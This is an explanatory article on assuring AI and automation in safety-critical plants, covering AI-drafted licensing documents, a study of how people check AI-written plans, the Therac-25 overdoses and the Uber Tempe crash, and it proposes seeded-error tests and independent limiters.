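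The York team uses AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument about a machine-learning component. Because the arm learned in simulation, the team also has to justify the simulator by providing evidence that its physics is accurate and that the simulated glovebox resembles the real one. Imrie values tests that deliberately make the system fail, since the results show how well the team understands the system's behaviour.

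The project led to a workshop at York's Institute for Safe Autonomy, with participants from universities, industry and regulators. The workshop featured the glovebox arm as its example. Erwin Lopez of RAICo1, the collaboration's laboratory, gave a talk, as did Andrew White of ONR, a principal author of the joint paper. The groups discussed priority challenges for assurance and found that many were common to the whole sector. They broadly agreed that progress would require coordinated work, and they showed strong interest in end-to-end project demonstrations. Such a demonstration would probably teach more than another discussion, because it would require a complete safety case that a regulator could then check for weaknesses.

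The joint paper also uses a glovebox as an example, and suggests that the risk of an AI damaging the container may be negligible compared with the benefit of keeping workers away from radiation. This is plausible, but a company would still need figures for both the risk and the benefit, including the dose to anyone who has to reach in and free a stuck robot.

### Can AI write the safety documents?

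Companies also use AI to prepare the documents that regulators read. TerraPower's founder, Bill Gates, told Cowboy State Daily that the company, which is building a reactor in Wyoming, uses AI to check designs and help with paperwork such as NRC permits.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra object that writing licensing documents is itself safety work. They were writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf has worked on safety audits for nuclear plants, according to Oeko-Institut's *Beyond artificial safety*.

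For example, suppose an engineer has to write that a backup pump starts within ten seconds. The engineer looks up the test to support this and notices that it was done in summer, but the pump's oil is much thicker in winter. This could lead to a new test or a heater for the pump. A language model could write the same sentence and cite the test correctly. A reviewer might confirm that the test report says ten seconds and move on. The document would then contain no false statements, even though nobody had considered whether the pump starts as quickly in winter.

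People who use AI drafts reply that experts remain in charge. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI can get a document "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but the expert then has to examine it and is responsible for the result. The time saved can go into developing and testing safety measures. Laura de Sousa Oliveira of the University of Wyoming has a project that will use a language model to coordinate established simulation programs. She tests her group's AI tools on calculations with known answers.

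This is a good reply for routine work. Copying a table or reformatting a reference rarely teaches an engineer anything about a pump, and a known answer is an excellent check on a calculation. The reply is weaker for the argument that connects the evidence to a claim of safety, because there is usually no known answer to check that argument against. An engineer also can't tell from a draft that is 90 per cent finished which 10 per cent is missing.

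De Sousa Oliveira doesn't want students to use AI for calculations they are still learning, because they need to understand the process first. This supports part of Khlaaf and Guerra's case, because expert review depends on expertise that people gain partly by doing the work AI would now do for them.

The NRC may also have fewer experienced reviewers to catch mistakes. Commissioner Bradley Crowell says in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* that the agency has lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The NRC says AI can strengthen its review of complex applications. If an applicant and the NRC used similar models, both might overlook the same gap in an application.

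Researchers could test part of this dispute by giving two groups of engineers the same plant data with several hidden problems. One group would write a safety argument from scratch, and the other would review an AI draft. The researchers would then count the problems each group found and the hours it spent. Until someone runs such a trial, it seems reasonable to let AI search, format and cross-check while engineers write the safety argument themselves.

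### Matching questions to evidence

| What a regulator may ask | Evidence that could help answer it |
|---|---|
| How much harm could the AI cause? | A calculation that assumes the worst combination of commands it can send |
| Can a person check its output in time? | Timed trials with licensed operators, compared with how fast the plant changes |
| Who is responsible for the controls? | A named operator role, and tests of handing control over and back |
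| Does the protection work without the AI? | A review of shared sensors, power and maintenance, and tests with the AI frozen or sending bad commands |
| Are the limits complete? | A hazard analysis that covers speed, repetition and combinations of commands |
| Can the fallback recover the plant? | Tests that start near the limits, where the fallback would take over |
| How often will the protection have to act? | Counts from trial operation, a stated maximum and a plan for exceeding it |
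| Could an intruder change its behaviour? | Attempts to alter the limits, sensor readings and training data |
| What happens after an update? | Version records, repeated tests, a new count of demands and a way to restore the old version |
| Does the simulator match the plant? | Measurements from the real equipment, including cases where the two disagree |
| Does anyone understand the safety case? | Engineers who can explain each claim and trace it to its evidence without the AI |

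## How well people check the plans they are shown

Rover drivers review a route before sending it, and accelerator operators approve a script before it moves a magnet. Both arrangements rely on a competent person to read the plan and stop it if it is bad. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether ordinary users do this and found that they trusted flawed plans about as often as good ones. Trained operators were the last safeguard in the Therac-25 radiation overdoses and in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, and they did not prevent the harm.

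### Trust that matches performance

People have *calibrated trust* in a system if they rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* means relying on it when it is wrong, such as by approving a plan that opens the wrong valve. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or rewriting a good plan.

An operator can be right about most plans and still rely too much on the AI. If 95 plans in 100 are good, an operator who approves all 100 without reading them is right 95 per cent of the time but approves all five bad ones. Judging a human approval step therefore requires knowing how often operators stop bad plans and how often they stop good ones.

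### Six errands and 248 people

Gaole He and colleagues recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248 after excluding those who failed attention checks and four who produced mostly poor plans. The participants did six everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an early language model. The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action. The actions were simulated, so no real money was transferred.

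The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 60. One group could only watch. Another could edit the plan before execution, a third could check and correct each action during execution, and the fourth could do both. The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted an answer as calibrated if it was "yes" for a plan with the top mark on their five-point quality scale, or "no" for a plan with any lower mark.

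| Task | Assistant's plan | Participants whose trust in the plan was calibrated (range across groups) | Correct results, watching only | Correct results, involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Good | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
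| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

The people who could only watch trusted the good plans 87 per cent of the time on average and the flawed ones 86 per cent of the time, so their approval was almost useless for telling the two apart. If 50 plans in 1,000 were flawed, an approval step with these rates would reject seven of them, along with about 120 good ones.

This measure is harsh in one respect. The researchers counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan was flawed, but it still led to the correct result in 78 per cent of the runs that participants only watched.

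The currency task is a clearer test. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both in one step, so the assistant carried out only one. Every run failed unless someone edited the plan, yet 80 to 89 per cent of the participants who couldn't edit it said they trusted it. Those who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step in two, and the tutorial had covered the rule of one action per step, but only 10 to 13 per cent of their runs ended correctly.

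The plan for the trip task was good, so participants were right to trust it, but during execution the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could check each action raised the success rate from 6 per cent to about 22 per cent, so most of them still accepted a wrong itinerary.

### What involvement changed

He et al. expected that people who worked on the plan or followed its execution would judge the assistant more critically. Neither kind of involvement significantly improved calibrated trust. Participants who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating and were less confident in the plans, but were no better at telling good plans from bad.

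Editing also damaged some good plans. When participants edited the alarm plan and the assistant then executed it automatically, the success rate was 75 per cent, compared with 95 per cent when nobody intervened. Involvement during execution helped more, but the benefit was statistically significant only in the trip task. Across all six tasks, 54 per cent of results were correct when people only watched and 56 per cent when they took part in both planning and execution.

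He et al. suspect that the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of each request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Such trust is especially a problem for transparent planning, because a neat list of steps is easier to read but may also make a plan look more reliable than it is.

### From errands to control rooms

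Licensed operators would probably do better than these participants because they know their plant, have practised what to do when it goes wrong, and are responsible for the result. The participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and a mistake in the simulation hurt nobody. The rover's drivers improved Claude's route around the sand ripples, which suggests that experts with good information can review plans effectively.

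Other differences could make checking harder for operators, however. Half the plans in the experiment were flawed, but a planner good enough for a plant to consider should make far fewer mistakes, and people tend to miss failures more often when failures are rare. Newer models would probably avoid slips as simple as the missing transaction, so the remaining mistakes may be harder to see. Familiarity doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants had slightly worse calibrated trust in the results, although using a phone assistant is very different from knowing a reactor.

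The experiment therefore can't give a detection rate for a control room, but it is good evidence that a readable plan and an edit button are not enough by themselves. Plant managers who want to rely on their operators' approval should measure how many faults the operators find in plans for the plant's own equipment.

### "Malfunction 54"

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with X-rays or electron beams. It massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, according to *Medical Devices*, an appendix to a book by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs two of the overdoses, which happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

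On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator was preparing to give a man 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation) from the electron beam. She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, noticed the mistake and corrected it. The screen showed that the settings were "verified" and the beam was ready. But she had made the correction so quickly that one part of the software used the new mode while another kept settings for the old one. Apparently, no check compared the two, so the machine did not follow the readable, correct settings on her screen.

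She started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on its side described only as a "dose input 2" error. The display showed 6 units delivered of the 202 she had requested. The machine often stopped like this, and in the past it had only been an inconvenience. It also classed this stop as low priority, so she pressed "P" to proceed.

The patient had received a massive overdose and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator, outside the shielded room, could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died five months after the overdose. Later simulations estimated his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed amount.

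Pressing "P" was over-reliance, but the operator had almost no information to support a better decision. The message was meaningless, the dose reading was wrong, and she could neither see nor hear the patient. A more suspicious operator might have spared him the second exposure, but the message appeared only after the first, so no response to it could have prevented that one.

After the first accident, the manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the fault, and one of its engineers reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The centre started using the machine again on 7 April. The second accident happened four days later, when the same operator made the same correction for another patient and "Malfunction 54" appeared again. This time she rushed into the room instead of pressing "P", but the patient had already received a fatal dose.

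Doctors and physicists also relied too much on the machine. At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, staff did not attribute an earlier patient's injury to an overdose. AECL had told them that recent modifications had reduced the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000.

An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error but had independent protective circuits. At the University of Chicago, new students edited the settings in unusual ways and kept tripping the machine's fuses and breakers, sometimes three times a week. The circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for this protection.

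This is close to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of protection. Leveson and Turner call the Therac-25's user interface "really a side issue", and the sequence of events at Tyler supports their view. A clearer message would have helped after the first exposure, but independent circuits could have prevented that exposure. Designers have not fully learned this lesson. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written decades later, Leveson warns that where designers still use hardware backups, software often controls those backups.

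### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

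| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification and doesn't predict a collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
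| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered them during tests.

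Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The delay was meant to give the software time to confirm the danger or the operator time to take over. But no alert sounded when the delay began, so the design relied on the operator to notice the emergency.

That second mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43 miles an hour, or 19.3 metres a second, and had about 22 metres left. Its brakes could slow it by about 9 metres a second every second on that road, so a full stop needed

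19.3²/(2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres.

Full braking at that instant would just about have stopped the car in time. Brakes take a moment to act, so the car might still have hit her, but at much less than the actual 39 miles an hour. When the delay ended, the car was less than 4 metres from her. Uber's software also limited its braking to about three-quarters of the car's maximum, and it didn't brake hard at all if that would only soften a crash rather than prevent it.

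The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it while the experimental software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. This was the manufacturer's own simulation and it assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre also tested a standard Volvo against a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

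### Why the supervisor wasn't watching

The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the operator's distraction by her phone. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. When the operator looked up, the car was about 18 metres from the point of impact and needed roughly 20 metres to stop, even if she had braked instantly.

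She had completed a three-week training course, driven the same route 73 times under the software's control, and received a reward for her performance. The NTSB attributes her lack of attention partly to *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than it requires. It cites research showing that the effect is stronger when the system rarely fails.

Uber had reason to suspect a problem, because it had already identified 18 operators who broke its rule against using phones. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. A few months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second person in each car. Uber later restored the second operator, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

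The Tyler and Tempe accidents are relevant because both operators were trained, worked with real equipment, and had become used to a machine that usually caused no harm, though nobody in either case was reading a plan written by a language model.

### What a useful approval needs

An approver first needs enough time to notice a request, understand it and act on it, and the equipment then has to respond before it reaches a dangerous state. At Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, which gave the supervisor no real chance to respond. A plant should therefore compare its operators' measured response times with the speed of the process. NuHF-Claw's approval rule for overloaded operators could easily fail this test.

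The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. At Tempe, the car kept going while the software waited. For most plans, it would be safer to treat silence as a refusal. If waiting is dangerous, the fallback has to start without permission. This proposal is based on the accident, and the investigators did not test it.

Individual cases suggest that approvers also need information that the planner doesn't have, as the rover's drivers did at the sand ripples. The Therac-25 operator might have stopped after the first exposure if she had been able to see her patient. In a chemical plant, the approval screen could show a reading from a thermometer that the planner doesn't use.

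He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step of a plan. In the currency task, the user would have seen one transaction where there should have been two. This seems well worth testing because it would also show operators how the executor will interpret an approved sentence.

Requests should be few, and each should explain what is at stake. Suppose an operator receives 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A dangerous one then arrives about every 20 working days, after 999 safe ones. If well-tested rules can approve 45 of the 50 automatically without letting a dangerous one through, the operator has ten times as long for each of the remaining five, and one in 100 of those is dangerous. Fewer requests could help because frequent harmless stops had taught the operator at Tyler to press "P". Her case doesn't show how many requests are too many, though, so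 the proposal needs a trial.

The wording of a warning matters too. "Measured dose doesn't match the prescription: check the patient" would have been more useful than the Therac-25's "Malfunction 54". The operator's response shouldn't be too easy, either. Leveson and Turner criticise a change that let Therac-25 operators confirm existing values by pressing return, because it made the machine easier to use at the expense of safety. Retyping the crucial value takes a few seconds, which is reasonable for a rare and dangerous action, but it would soon become another habit if every request required it.

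A plant can measure how well its operators check plans by adding *seeded errors*, deliberate faults in some of the plans they review. Airport security does something similar when software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. If an operator catches 59 seeded faults in a row, the plant can be 95 per cent confident that the operator misses fewer than one in 20 faults of that kind, because

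0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

At one fault a week, this would take more than a year, so a plant might pool a whole crew's results. The operators should know that such tests happen but not when. Software must also block every seeded plan from reaching the equipment, even if someone approves it. For control rooms, this too is a reasoned proposal. Its main weakness is that the people who write the faults may not think of the mistakes the planner will actually make. Real mistakes that operators missed would be good additions to the collection.

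The best-supported requirement is a limiter or protection system that doesn't depend on the approver. The Therac-20's circuits worked despite the same software error, and the Volvo simulations and tests suggest that independent braking would have prevented or softened the Tempe crash.

Suppose a planner produces ten dangerous plans a year. An excellent approver who stops nine of them lets one through every year. A poor approver who stops only one in seven, about the rate at which He and colleagues' watchers stopped flawed plans, lets through more than eight. But if the plant also has an independent limiter like the one in the robot cell, which misses one dangerous command in 1,000, a dangerous plan gets past both the poor approver and the limiter only about once every 120 years.

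The limiter can't replace the approver completely. It can stop a robot arm that gets too close to a worker, but it won't detect that the plan puts the wrong part in the welder. An approver who doesn't have to watch the distance has more time to check the part.
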